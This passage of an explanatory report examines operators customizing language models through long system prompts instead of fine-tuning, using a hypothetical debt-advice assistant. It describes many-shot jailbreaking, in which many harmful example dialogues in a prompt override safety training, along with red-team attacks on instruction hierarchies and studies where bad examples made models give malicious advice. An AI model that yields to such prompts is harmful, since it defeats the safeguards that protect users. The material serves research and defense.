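# Who answers for an AI system whose behavior is set by a long prompt

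## How customization moved from training into prompts

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text continues. A few providers, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models and sell access to them. Many products with other names, such as a bank's chat assistant or a tool that drafts legal letters, run on one of these models. The business that builds such a product, called the operator, usually wants to customize the general-purpose model by setting its tone and limiting what it will discuss.

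An operator can customize a model by having it trained further on the operator's own examples, or by writing instructions that go to the model with every request. The two methods can produce much the same assistant, but they leave very different traces and allow different people to check the result. Writing instructions is now the usual method, and in 2026 OpenAI began to close the training option to its customers.

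### Weights, tokens and the prompt stack

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable each possible continuation of a text is. The weights stay fixed while people use the model. Fine-tuning is further training on a customer's examples, which changes the weights and produces a new model. OpenAI's developer guide *Model optimization* describes the usual steps. The customer collects example conversations, uploads them as a file, starts a training job and tests the resulting model.

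Models process text in tokens, fragments that average about four characters in English. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one request. Because the model retains nothing between requests, the operator's software resends the whole text each time, including earlier turns of the conversation.

That text has several authors. The provider may put some of its own at the top. The operator writes the system prompt, which sets out how the model should behave in the product. The user's messages come next. Third parties write the rest, often without knowing it, because web pages that the product looks up and letters that the user uploads also become part of the text. Together, these layers make up the prompt stack. They reach the model as one long sequence of tokens, although providers train their models to give some layers priority over others.

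In *AISPA*, a study of system prompts in commercial products, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the system prompt the main way developers turn a general model into a specific product. Users normally cannot see it. Lin and colleagues grant that developers have a partly legitimate reason to hide it, since secrecy protects the product from attack and its design from copying. But users then cannot tell whether the instructions put the company's interests ahead of their own.

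A hypothetical firm that advises people in debt wants an assistant on its website. It has 500 sample conversations of about 120 tokens (90 words) each, with a client's question and a good adviser's answer. The firm can fine-tune a model on them, or it can leave the model's weights unchanged and paste all 500 into the system prompt, which takes about 60,000 tokens. The second option works because a model can adopt a pattern from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. They call it many-shot prompting when one prompt contains dozens to thousands of examples.

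### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

For a few years, fine-tuning was a mass product. OpenAI opened it to any paying developer for its GPT-3.5 model in August 2023, and by April 2024 thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). The company was still recommending it to large businesses in 2025. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, recalls that OpenAI compared a standard GPT model to a suit off the rack and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

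OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning in three steps, according to its page of retired products. On May 7, 2026, it closed fine-tuning to organizations that had never fine-tuned a model on its platform. On July 2, 2026, it also shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers lose the ability to start training jobs.

Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the base model, the general model from which each one was trained. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, an August 2026 version of the same page, set October 23, 2026 as the end for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their fine-tuned versions shut down on January 14, 2027. These two dates cover every base model that OpenAI's guide lists as open to fine-tuning. A customer who trains a model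 on January 5, the last possible day, can use it for nine days, though OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running past its shutdown date.

In *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), an article on a technology website, Digital Matters concludes that owners of these models have no OpenAI base model left to retrain on. It adds that OpenAI gave three months' notice for this group, although its policy promises at least six months for generally available models.

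The debt-advice firm has never fine-tuned a model, and since May 2026 it has not been able to start doing so at OpenAI. It can still put its 60,000 tokens in a prompt there, but it has to go elsewhere to fine-tune.

### How many operators prompt and how many fine-tune

One company's decision is weak evidence about an industry, and the surveys show a less dramatic change. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had agents in use or in a pilot. Agents here are products in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. Fourteen teams used off-the-shelf models without changing the weights. Five fine-tuned models on examples, at least for some clients, and four of those five combined the fine-tuned models with ordinary ones. One used a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores for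 its answers instead of from sample answers. Pan and colleagues found the teams partly through their own professional contacts, mostly in the Americas, and they warn against reading the numbers as fixed rates for the industry.

Larger but less rigorous surveys had similar results. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* drew 1,340 responses in late 2025, and 57 percent of the organizations did not fine-tune. They relied on prompts and on retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and pastes them into the prompt. LangChain sells tools for building agents, and 63 percent of its respondents worked in technology. In an earlier 2025 survey of AI engineers by the investment firm Amplify Partners, 41 percent of respondents said they fine-tuned, which the firm found surprising. That is roughly consistent with LangChain's result, which leaves up to 43 percent who fine-tune something.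 Although the surveys had different respondents, both suggest that most operators only prompt and a large minority also train. Neither survey followed the same firms over time, so they can't show how many gave up fine-tuning for prompts.

The growth of prompts is easier to document. Datadog, which monitors other companies' software, analyzed traffic from more than a thousand customers for its *State of AI Engineering*. In March 2026, system prompts made up 69 percent of the tokens these customers sent to models. The share is so high partly because software resends the same system prompt with each request, so it measures traffic, not how much text anyone wrote. Over a year, tokens per request more than doubled for the median customer and quadrupled for the heaviest users. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a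 service that forwards requests to many providers' models. The average prompt in that study grew roughly fourfold, according to Buteau's *AI traffic is becoming workflow traffic*. Both growth figures count whole prompts, including conversation history and retrieved documents. Lin and colleagues measured system prompts alone and found that their average length rose from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 in 2025.

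Prompt lengths vary widely around these averages. In a survey that Pan and colleagues ran alongside their interviews, 52 percent of deployed agents had prompts under 500 tokens, about a page of text, while a few had more than 10,000. The interviews suggest that the long prompts occur in products that serve outside clients and need extensive rules about what the model must not do. A debt-advice assistant is one such product, although a 60,000-token prompt would be long even for this group.

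### Why prompts won

The most obvious cause is that context windows grew. According to Datadog, those of leading models went from 128,000 tokens to up to two million in the two years to 2026. The 500 example conversations would have filled nearly half of the older window, but they take up 3 percent of the newer one. OpenAI's guide still lists the ability to train on more examples than fit in a single request as an advantage of fine-tuning. That advantage shrinks as the window grows, and it no longer applies to a firm with 500 short examples.

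Providers charge by the token, so longer prompts cost more. With prompt caching, the provider stores the processed form of a prompt's unchanging opening part and charges less to reuse it. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists input for GPT-6.1 Sol, which the company released in September 2026, at $2 per million tokens, or $0.10 per million when it comes from the cache. The firm's 60,000 tokens of examples therefore cost 12 cents per request without caching and 0.6 cents with it. If the assistant handles 1,000 requests in a working day, and the firm pays once for a 12-hour cache at 2.5 times the normal input price, the examples cost about $6.30 that day, compared with $120 without caching. On the smaller GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million tokens, they would cost $6 even without caching.

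However, caching can explain only part of the shift, since most operators hardly use it. Datadog found that only 28 percent of calls to models that support caching read any tokens from the cache. It thinks the usual cause is prompt layout, because if text that changes between calls comes too early in the prompt, the provider cannot reuse what follows.

OpenAI says it is dropping self-serve fine-tuning because its models have improved. In an email to developers, quoted by Sawers, the company wrote that newer base models are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models", and that prompting had become cheaper and faster, so fewer customers needed fine-tuning. This is the seller's own account, and in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one customer suspected that OpenAI simply wanted to save money. Both explanations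 may be true. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did say, independently, that existing models already met their needs without further training.

The short life of base models may matter more than the price of tokens. The GPT-5 version dated August 7, 2025 shuts down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 retires in the weeks that follow, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). When a provider retires a base model, models fine-tuned from it stop working too, and their owners must train again on a successor, if the provider offers one for training. Teams told Pan and colleagues that one reason to avoid fine-tuning is that it takes a lot of work, which they would have to repeat for each new version of the base model.

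An operator can send the same 60,000-token prompt to a new model on the day it appears, but the model may respond to it differently. Pan and colleagues describe teams whose prompts and tests were so closely fitted to one model's behavior that a newer model broke the product, and at least one team kept old models running for that reason. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the results before they switch. If an operator skips this step, nobody has tested how the product behaves with the new model, even though its prompt is unchanged.

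### Where fine-tuning continues

Other providers have not followed OpenAI. According to Sawers, business customers can still fine-tune Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so an operator can train one on its own machines, and no provider can switch it off. A third of the organizations in LangChain's survey were investing in the equipment and skills to run models themselves, which such training requires, though many may never train anything.

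Microsoft has even been promoting fine-tuning, on a service that offers both OpenAI's models and open ones. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a February blog post, argues that fine-tuning changes how a model behaves, while prompts and retrieval do not. It reports that fine-tuning raised accuracy from 70–80 percent to 88–95 percent and cut prompts from 800–1,200 tokens to 200–400. The post does not explain how these figures were measured, and it advertises a paid service. Still, the reduction in tokens is plausible, because rules and examples trained into the weights can be left out of the prompt. Microsoft also retires fine-tuned models, first ending training on an old base model and later stopping the fine-tuned versions from running.

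Speed is another reason to train. Among the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, four had to deliver answers within a strict time limit, and three of those had changed a model's weights. Pan and colleagues say four teams are too few to establish a rule. But according to OpenAI's guide, fine-tuning also allows shorter prompts and faster replies, and a small trained model can replace a large one on a narrow task. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI products, as saying that a few firms with their own research teams train models more than ever, while everyone else adjusts what surrounds the model, chiefly its prompts, tools and tests.

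Specialists still use fine-tuning. For an ordinary operator with a few hundred examples and no machine-learning staff, prompting is the default, and at OpenAI it will soon be the only option.

### Three questions about accountability

When the debt-advice firm chooses between its two options, it also decides, probably without meaning to, who will be able to check its assistant. Accountability depends on who reviews the customization before anyone uses it, who can audit it afterwards, and who answers for the harm if it goes wrong. These are separate questions, and settling one doesn't settle the others. For example, a firm may review its prompt carefully but keep no old versions, so an auditor who arrives a year later can't see what the prompt said at the time.

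When an operator fine-tunes a model on a provider's platform, it submits a file of examples and the provider runs a job that produces a new model. The provider can inspect the file or require the new model to pass a test before anyone can use it. The provider has no such opportunity with a system prompt, which arrives with the first request and which the operator's staff can change between one client and the next. Review then depends on the operator's own rules about who may change the prompt, who must approve the change and what records to keep. Many operators have few such rules. In *The 2025 AI Engineering Report*, a talk on the Amplify Partners survey, Yaron (2025) said that 70 percent of respondents updated their prompts at least monthly and that 31 percent had no structured way of managing them.

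An auditor needs to know which prompt was in use on a given day and which model received it. Anyone who reads English can read the 500 conversations in a prompt, unlike a table of weights, but only if somebody kept the text. OpenAI used to let developers store reusable prompts on its platform. It set November 30, 2026 as the end of that feature and told developers to move the text into their own code, so operators are now responsible for keeping the history of their prompts. The text alone may not show what the assistant told clients. A behavioral test, which examines what the system does, requires both the old prompt and the old model, and the provider may have retired that model by the time of the audit.

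Suppose the assistant tells a client to pay off a credit card before her overdue rent, and she loses her home. The advice may have come from a bad example among the 500, from a weakness in the model that no example corrected, or from a sentence in a letter that the client uploaded. If the firm had fine-tuned the model on a provider's platform, the provider would at least have run the training job and hosted a model made for this one customer. With the prompt, the provider supplied the same weights it supplies to everyone else, and the only things specific to this assistant are in a text that the firm wrote and perhaps nobody else has read.

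## How examples in a prompt change a model, compared with fine-tuning

The debt-advice firm assumes that putting 500 conversations in a prompt will have the same effect as fine-tuning a model on them, which is true for many purposes. With enough examples, a prompt can even override a model's safety training, as fine-tuning can. But a model applies what it learns from a prompt differently from what it learns in training, and mistakes in the examples also spread differently.

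### Learning without a change in the weights

If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with one more English word, a capable model will translate that word without being asked to. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) use this case in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* to illustrate in-context learning, which researchers first demonstrated in OpenAI's GPT-3. The examples change the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes each time it reads a text. The activations at the end of the prompt depend on everything before them, so the examples make some continuations more probable and others less.

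Researchers only partly understand how examples in a prompt change a model's behavior. Induction heads probably contribute. These are parts of the model that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and make whatever followed it more likely to follow again. If the prompt shows 500 anxious clients each getting a calm, practical answer, the next anxious client will probably get one too.

### The many-shot scaling law

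In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) measured how this effect grows with the number of examples. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. They filled prompts with invented conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then asked a new harmful question. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 did not give harmful answers after five such examples, but consistently did after 256. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to produce harmful answers from all five models they tested, from four companies.

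The growth followed a formula:

L(n) = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and L(n) is the expected negative log-likelihood of a given answer, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the answer, averaged over many questions. L is 0 when the model gives the answer a probability of 1, and it rises as the answer becomes less likely. exp(−L) converts the average back into a typical probability. C sets the starting point, since L(1) = C + K. The exponent α is the speed at which the model learns from further examples. K is a floor under L. If K is above zero, the typical probability never exceeds exp(−K), however long the prompt gets.

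The table uses invented values to compare how the formula behaves at C = 4 and C = 8, with α set to 0.5 and K to 0.

| Examples | L if C = 4 | Typical probability | L if C = 8 | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 2 | 14% | 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 1 | 37% | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 61% | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1,024 | 0.125 | 88% | 0.25 | 78% |

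Doubling C makes a single example almost harmless, but when α is 1/2, the model still reaches the same point with four times as many examples. (In general the factor is 2^(1/α), so it is larger when α is smaller.) Anil and colleagues tracked C and α through Anthropic's usual safety training, and then through extra training on many-shot attacks paired with harmless answers. Both kinds of training raised C, but α hardly changed. The attack therefore needed more examples to work, but an attacker with a long enough context window could still supply them.

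The same kind of curve appeared on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions. The firm's examples should therefore keep helping as it adds more, though each one helps less than the last. But a provider's defense that stops a model from learning bad habits from a prompt may also stop it from learning good ones. Anil and colleagues urged developers to consider the risks of long prompts alongside those of customer fine-tuning, because in-context learning is simpler and cheaper than fine-tuning and can also override safety training.

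### Later tests of the law

The finding about α did not hold everywhere. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on about 4,000 examples that mixed ordinary conversations with many-shot attacks and proper refusals. They also used input cleaning, in which the operator's software removes markers that make a user's text look like the assistant's earlier replies. Training flattened the curve and, on some test sets, eliminated the slope. In a test where 48 examples showed an assistant insulting people, the original model replied appropriately 3 or 4 percent of the time, depending on which of two AI judges scored the replies. The retrained model did so 97 to 100 percent of the time and could still learn a harmless task from examples.

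Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where Anil and colleagues had failed because their training data included attacks with disguised markers. Their model was small, though, with a window of only 8,192 tokens. On one of the four test sets, adding examples still made the attack somewhat more effective. They projected that it would start to work on the retrained model at roughly 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is a little over half the length of the firm's prompt.

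The length of a prompt may by itself weaken a model's refusals. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) padded prompts with up to 128,000 tokens of different material before asking Llama and Qwen models 50 harmful questions that models had refused when asked directly. Harmless questions and answers weakened the Llama models' refusals at least as much as harmful ones did. So did a single harmless exchange repeated many times, and meaningless filler text. The attacks' success rose, fell and rose again near the maximum length, rather than improving steadily as the scaling law would suggest.

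However, most of these tests also opened with an instruction meant to undermine the model's safety training. When the instruction was innocuous, the models mostly resisted, and their resistance weakened mainly near the maximum length. The models also date from 2024. So the study doesn't show that 60,000 tokens of decent debt advice would make a current model unsafe, but it gives the firm a reason to run its safety tests with the full prompt in place. A model that refuses a dangerous request sent alone may not refuse it at the end of a very long text.

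### Is a long prompt a kind of temporary fine-tuning?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that examples in a prompt are equivalent to fine-tuning, in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They recorded two small open-weight models' activations for a fixed harmful question as the number of harmful examples before it rose from 1 to 16. The activations gradually moved from the region typical of harmful requests, which the models refuse, to that typical of harmless ones.

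Chen and colleagues explain this drift as fine-tuning that happens while the model reads. Ordinary fine-tuning computes, for each example, how to nudge the weights so that the example's answer becomes more probable. Suppose that N examples in a prompt act like N such nudges. Then the activations Z for a new question x should shift by about

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z(x) · ∇ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ measures how badly the model predicts the answer in example i, and ∇ℓᵢ is the direction in weight space that would make the prediction worse. The minus sign reverses it. ∇Z(x) converts a small change in weights into a change in activations, η is the size of the step, and the sum runs over all N examples.

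The formula is a first-order approximation, so it holds only if the steps are small. It also assumes what most needs proof, that examples in a prompt act like small changes to the weights. Chen and colleagues adopt this assumption from earlier theoretical work, and their own experiments fit the formula imperfectly. Because the formula is a sum, the order of the examples should make no difference, but in practice it mattered a great deal. Without a defense, many-shot attacks from a standard test set succeeded 63.5 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding one example of a refusal at the end of the prompt cut this to 4.2 percent, while the same example at the beginning cut it only to 58 percent. Anil and colleagues had likewise found that refusals placed before an attack barely helped, whereas a plain warning before and after it lowered the success rate from 61 to 2 percent.

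The analogy with fine-tuning is therefore useful, and it has led to a defense that takes little effort. The refusal at the end also worked on two commercial models that were already much harder to attack. It cut the attack success rate from 10.2 to 4.5 percent on GPT-4o and from 10.5 to 4.2 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even if the analogy were exact, the adaptation would be ephemeral, as Chen and colleagues put it, lasting only as long as the request. A fine-tuned model behaves as it was trained to without any examples in its prompt, and an auditor who has the model can test it even if the training file is lost. A prompt's effect disappears with the prompt, so once the firm deletes a bad conversation from it, every later client gets the corrected version.

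### Applying what was learned to new questions

After fine-tuning on a statement such as "B's mother is A", models often cannot answer the question "Who is A's son?", although they answer it easily when the statement is in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this difference by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material through fine-tuning and in the prompt. The material consisted of invented facts, often with nonsense words, so that the model could not have learned the answers beforehand.

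One set contained 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, while the model with the whole set in its prompt was nearly perfect. Prompting also did much better on syllogisms, where the model had to combine two statements into a third. The advantage was smaller on a larger set that described 110 made-up categories of animals and objects, and it almost disappeared when the model had to work out everything about a category from one fact.

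The firm's sample conversations tell clients to deal with rent arrears before credit cards. If a client asks which of her debts can wait until the rent is paid, she is asking about the same rule in reverse. A model with the conversations in its prompt seems more likely to answer correctly than one that was only trained on them. But fine-tuning matched prompting, and in many cases beat it, when Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out reversals and other inferences from the data and added these to the training set. They also found that the model mixed up facts as prompts grew longer, so for the largest sets they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt.

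Fine-tuning does better on other material. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two on artificial languages, which are strings of symbols that follow a fixed grammar. Fine-tuning worked better on strings like those in the examples, and the two methods did equally well on unfamiliar ones. In-context learning also depended more on the symbols used, even when the grammar was identical. These results are compatible with Lampinen's, because learning a pattern from many examples is a different task from drawing a conclusion from a stated fact. Most questions to a debt adviser are routine, and the fine-tuned assistant might well handle those more consistently.

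### Narrow examples, broad misbehavior

The most worrying difference concerns bad examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with deliberately insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that insecure code presented as teaching material did not have this effect, so the code alone does not explain it.

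OpenAI researchers reproduced the result and extended it to ordinary advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including personal finance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers from any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. When someone needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the training file.

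The effect depends on how much of the data is bad. When Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers with correct ones, the degree of misalignment varied with the share of wrong answers. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where ordinary chat made up half of the training data, only one of six fine-tuned models became significantly misaligned. That model, trained on risky financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18 percent of the time. The damage can also be reversed, as Wang and colleagues showed by training the insecure-code model further on about 200 good samples.

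Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect, as Afonin and colleagues first showed. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant offering reckless financial advice and then asked it 64 general questions. When a user who had moved abroad complained of isolation, the model recommended cutting off the user's existing social support. When the prompt instead presented the same advice as documents to consult, fewer than 1 percent of answers were misaligned. The examples raised that share by 30 percentage points.

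Bad content caused harm, then, when the prompt presented it as behavior to continue, as sample conversations in a system prompt do. But the effect varied widely between models. Liu and colleagues found a smaller one in Grok 4.1 and none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Even in Gemini, it was strongest with two to eight examples and faded in longer prompts because the model began to refuse. This is the opposite of what the 2024 scaling law suggests, and it means that a long list of bad examples is not necessarily worse than a short one.

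*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that fine-tuning and prompting bring out the same bad character in a model. Wang and colleagues found some support for that idea in a pattern of activations, typical of toxic characters in the model's original training text, that was active in all their misaligned models. Li, Dai and colleagues measured how far each test question lay from the fine-tuning data, as represented in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models tended to answer more distant questions less maliciously. The correlation averaged −0.75 across four models, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. When the same models instead got eight malicious examples in a prompt, more distant questions tended to get more malicious answers. The correlation then averaged +0.43 and ranged from about zero to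 +0.77.

If this is right, a tester can look for trouble in a fine-tuned model by starting with questions close to its training data, but has no such guide for a prompt. Some of the difference may come from the material, however, because the fine-tuned models had learned from insecure code, whereas the examples in the prompt were openly malicious answers to general questions. Li and colleagues also relied on an AI judge whose scores agreed only moderately with a human's, a general weakness of this research. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cutoffs, and that two models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways. The 18 percent from one study and the 30 points from another therefore can't be compared directly.

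### How far the equivalence holds for the debt-advice firm

For tone, format and ordinary questions, prompting and fine-tuning are interchangeable enough that the firm can reasonably choose between them on price, speed and prompt length. A few wrong answers among 500 good ones are unlikely to make either assistant malicious, judging by studies that mixed bad data with good, though those studies concern fine-tuning. The smaller, more realistic danger is that a client whose situation resembles a bad example gets the bad advice.

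The equivalence does not extend to testing. If the firm had tested a fine-tuned version last year, it could learn little from the results about how the assistant would behave with the same conversations in a prompt, because the assistant could fail on different questions. The firm would have to test the prompt at its full length, on the model that clients will use. One batch of reckless answers had no measurable effect on GPT-5.5 but made Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehave on nearly a third of unrelated questions, and a reviewer could not have predicted that difference from the text of the prompt.

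## How reliably a model follows a long system prompt

Besides the 500 sample conversations, the debt-advice firm's system prompt contains rules, including one that the assistant must never advise paying a credit card before overdue rent. The rule shows what the firm wanted, but not how often the assistant complies. Researchers have found that compliance with rules of this general kind ranges from little more than half the time to nearly always, depending on the model.

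### How providers train models to rank instructions

A model has to learn in training to prefer the firm's rule to a client's request. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict, ranking the system message first, the user's message second and the output of tools such as a web search third. They generated artificial conflicts and trained GPT-3.5 to resolve them in favor of the higher-ranked source.

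OpenAI has since added a level. *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI study by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), gives the current order as system, developer, user, tool. The provider's text occupies the system level, and the firm's system prompt, despite its name, counts as a developer message.

Guo and colleagues define the ranking with sets of answers. B₀ is the set of all possible answers, and Cᵢ is the set of answers that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting from the top. Then

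Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose a firm's system prompt tells the model to recommend paying rent first, and a client asks for a reply in Polish. The model can follow both instructions, so it should. If she asks it to recommend paying her card first, it can't satisfy both her and the firm, so it should follow the firm's rule and ignore her request.

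Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-5-Mini this policy. Each exercise has a privileged instruction (such as never to reveal a certain PIN), a blank for a conflicting message, and a short program that checks whether an answer obeys the instruction. A second model, which has no safety guardrails, fills the blank by testing a draft on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revising it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. GPT-5-Mini then answers the final message several times, the program scores the answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. As GPT-5-Mini improves, the second model has to find harder messages.

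The instructions are simple so that a failure reflects wrong priorities rather than a lack of skill. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these exercises out, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95 to 83 percent.

A short program can't judge whether debt advice puts the rent first, so the firm has to hope that training with PINs carries over to the firm's rule. Much of it seems to carry over. Guo and colleagues tested the model on conversations of several turns in which people had tried to break earlier OpenAI models. Compliance rose from 83 to 95 percent when the developer's and user's instructions conflicted, but stayed at 86 percent when the provider's text conflicted with the developer's. The retrained model was also slightly worse at ordinary chat.

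OpenAI then paid 127 people to attack the models and offered a bounty for success. They succeeded on 36 percent of tasks against the original model and 12 percent against the retrained one, with an average of 52 attempts per task. Few debt clients are that persistent, so ordinary use should produce fewer failures.

### When the operator and the user disagree

OpenAI was testing its own model, whereas *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compared 32 model configurations from several providers. In 499 of its scenarios, the system prompt contained a rule and the user asked for something that would break it. The models followed the rule 84.6 percent of the time on average, with GPT-5.4 at 98.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.1 percent, and Qwen 3, an open-weight model, at 60.4 percent. In control scenarios without a conflict, the average was 96.6 percent, so the conflict itself probably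 caused most of the failures.

Models followed some kinds of rules much more reliably than others. They kept to permitted topics and attitudes 93.8 percent of the time, but retained required details from a record only 68.7 percent of the time. They obeyed a ban on one specific tool in 89.5 percent of cases, but a ban on all tools in only 53.2 percent.

The wording of the rule also affected compliance. On 99 scenarios with direct requests, compliance was 78.3 percent when the rule was stated plainly. It rose to 93.2 percent with firmer wording, which included an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. Adding a scripted refusal lowered the score to 85 percent, but the model then had to recite the script as well as obey the rule, so it may not have broken the original rule more often.

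Models are slightly less likely to follow the system prompt when a user's request conflicts with a rule without mentioning it. The average difference between direct and indirect conflicts was under three points across models, but Grok 4.20 obeyed the system prompt in 96.3 percent of direct conflicts and only 86.3 percent of indirect ones. Most conflicts with debt clients will be indirect. For example, a client might write that her card company phones every day while her landlord is patient, then ask for a payment plan for the month.

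Operators who run open-weight models themselves have more reason to worry that a model won't follow its system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports tests of eight models on conflicts between the system prompt and the user over formatting, wording and style. Some models favored the system prompt, some favored the user, and others favored neither. Larger versions of Google's Gemma 4 favored the system prompt more strongly than smaller ones. Llama 3.1 8B usually obeyed the user. Its activations indicated in advance which instruction it would follow, and by altering them the researchers raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13 to 53 percent in four test conflicts.

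Models are mostly trained and tested on instructions that conflict over details of an answer. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that existing training sets lack conflicts between two whole tasks, and that current models handle these poorly. The firm would face such a conflict if a client asked its assistant to write her a job application instead of asking about debt.

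### Dozens or hundreds of rules

A model can also break a rule that nobody has challenged, because the prompt contains so many rules. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When all 500 were required, the best model included 68 percent of them.

That result is out of date. The monitoring company Arize repeated the test in May 2026 and reports in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that newer models included all 500 words. At 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 still included 99 percent, apart from one dip, while Claude Opus 4.7 included about half. Arize acknowledges that including a word is only a stand-in for following instructions in general.

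GPT-5.5 did far worse on more demanding rules. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models by giving them between one and 12 rules for a short text, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a ban on a certain letter, and checking the results with a program. With seven rules, GPT-5.5 followed all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

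Vasileva found that the failures were nearly independent, meaning that breaking one rule barely changed the chance of breaking another. If a model obeys each of k rules with probability p, and the failures are fully independent, it obeys all of them with probability

P(all) = pᵏ

A model that follows each rule 99 percent of the time would follow ten rules together about 90 percent of the time, and 100 rules together about 37 percent of the time. In Vasileva's tests, the per-rule rate also fell as rules were added. Averaged over all models, it fit the formula 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1) for k rules, which gives 41 percent at eight rules. The models followed all eight in 5.7 percent of cases, well above 0.41⁸ (about 0.08 percent), because the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy rules with hard ones. Asking a model to plan first did not help. Letting it correct its answer, or picking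 the best of five, delayed the collapse in compliance by only one or two rules.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested rule lists as long as those in large system prompts. Five models wrote short essays with 10 to 160 rules to follow, most of which required or banned a word. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94 percent of essays at ten rules, 24 percent at 40 and none at 80. No other model exceeded 2 percent at 80. In *Instruction Capacity* (2026), each doubling from one rule to 128 reduced reliability by about the same amount, which suggests that adding rules reduces reliability even when the list is short.

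These results are more consistent with Arize's than they seem. Arize measured the share of rules that a model obeyed, so a score of 99 percent on 5,000 rules still means 50 missing words, whereas Vasileva and Eliav counted the answers that obeyed every rule. Their tests also demanded more than most products do, because every rule applied to every answer, while many of the firm's rules apply only to clients in a particular situation. *AGENTIF* (2025) used more realistic agent instructions, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and models still rarely followed the longest ones perfectly. The firm can therefore expect a good model to follow the rent rule in most conversations, but it can't assume that any given answer obeys the whole prompt.

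Putting rules in the system prompt does not by itself make a model follow them better. When Eliav moved 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, two models followed more of them and two followed fewer. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference.

### Long prompts and long conversations

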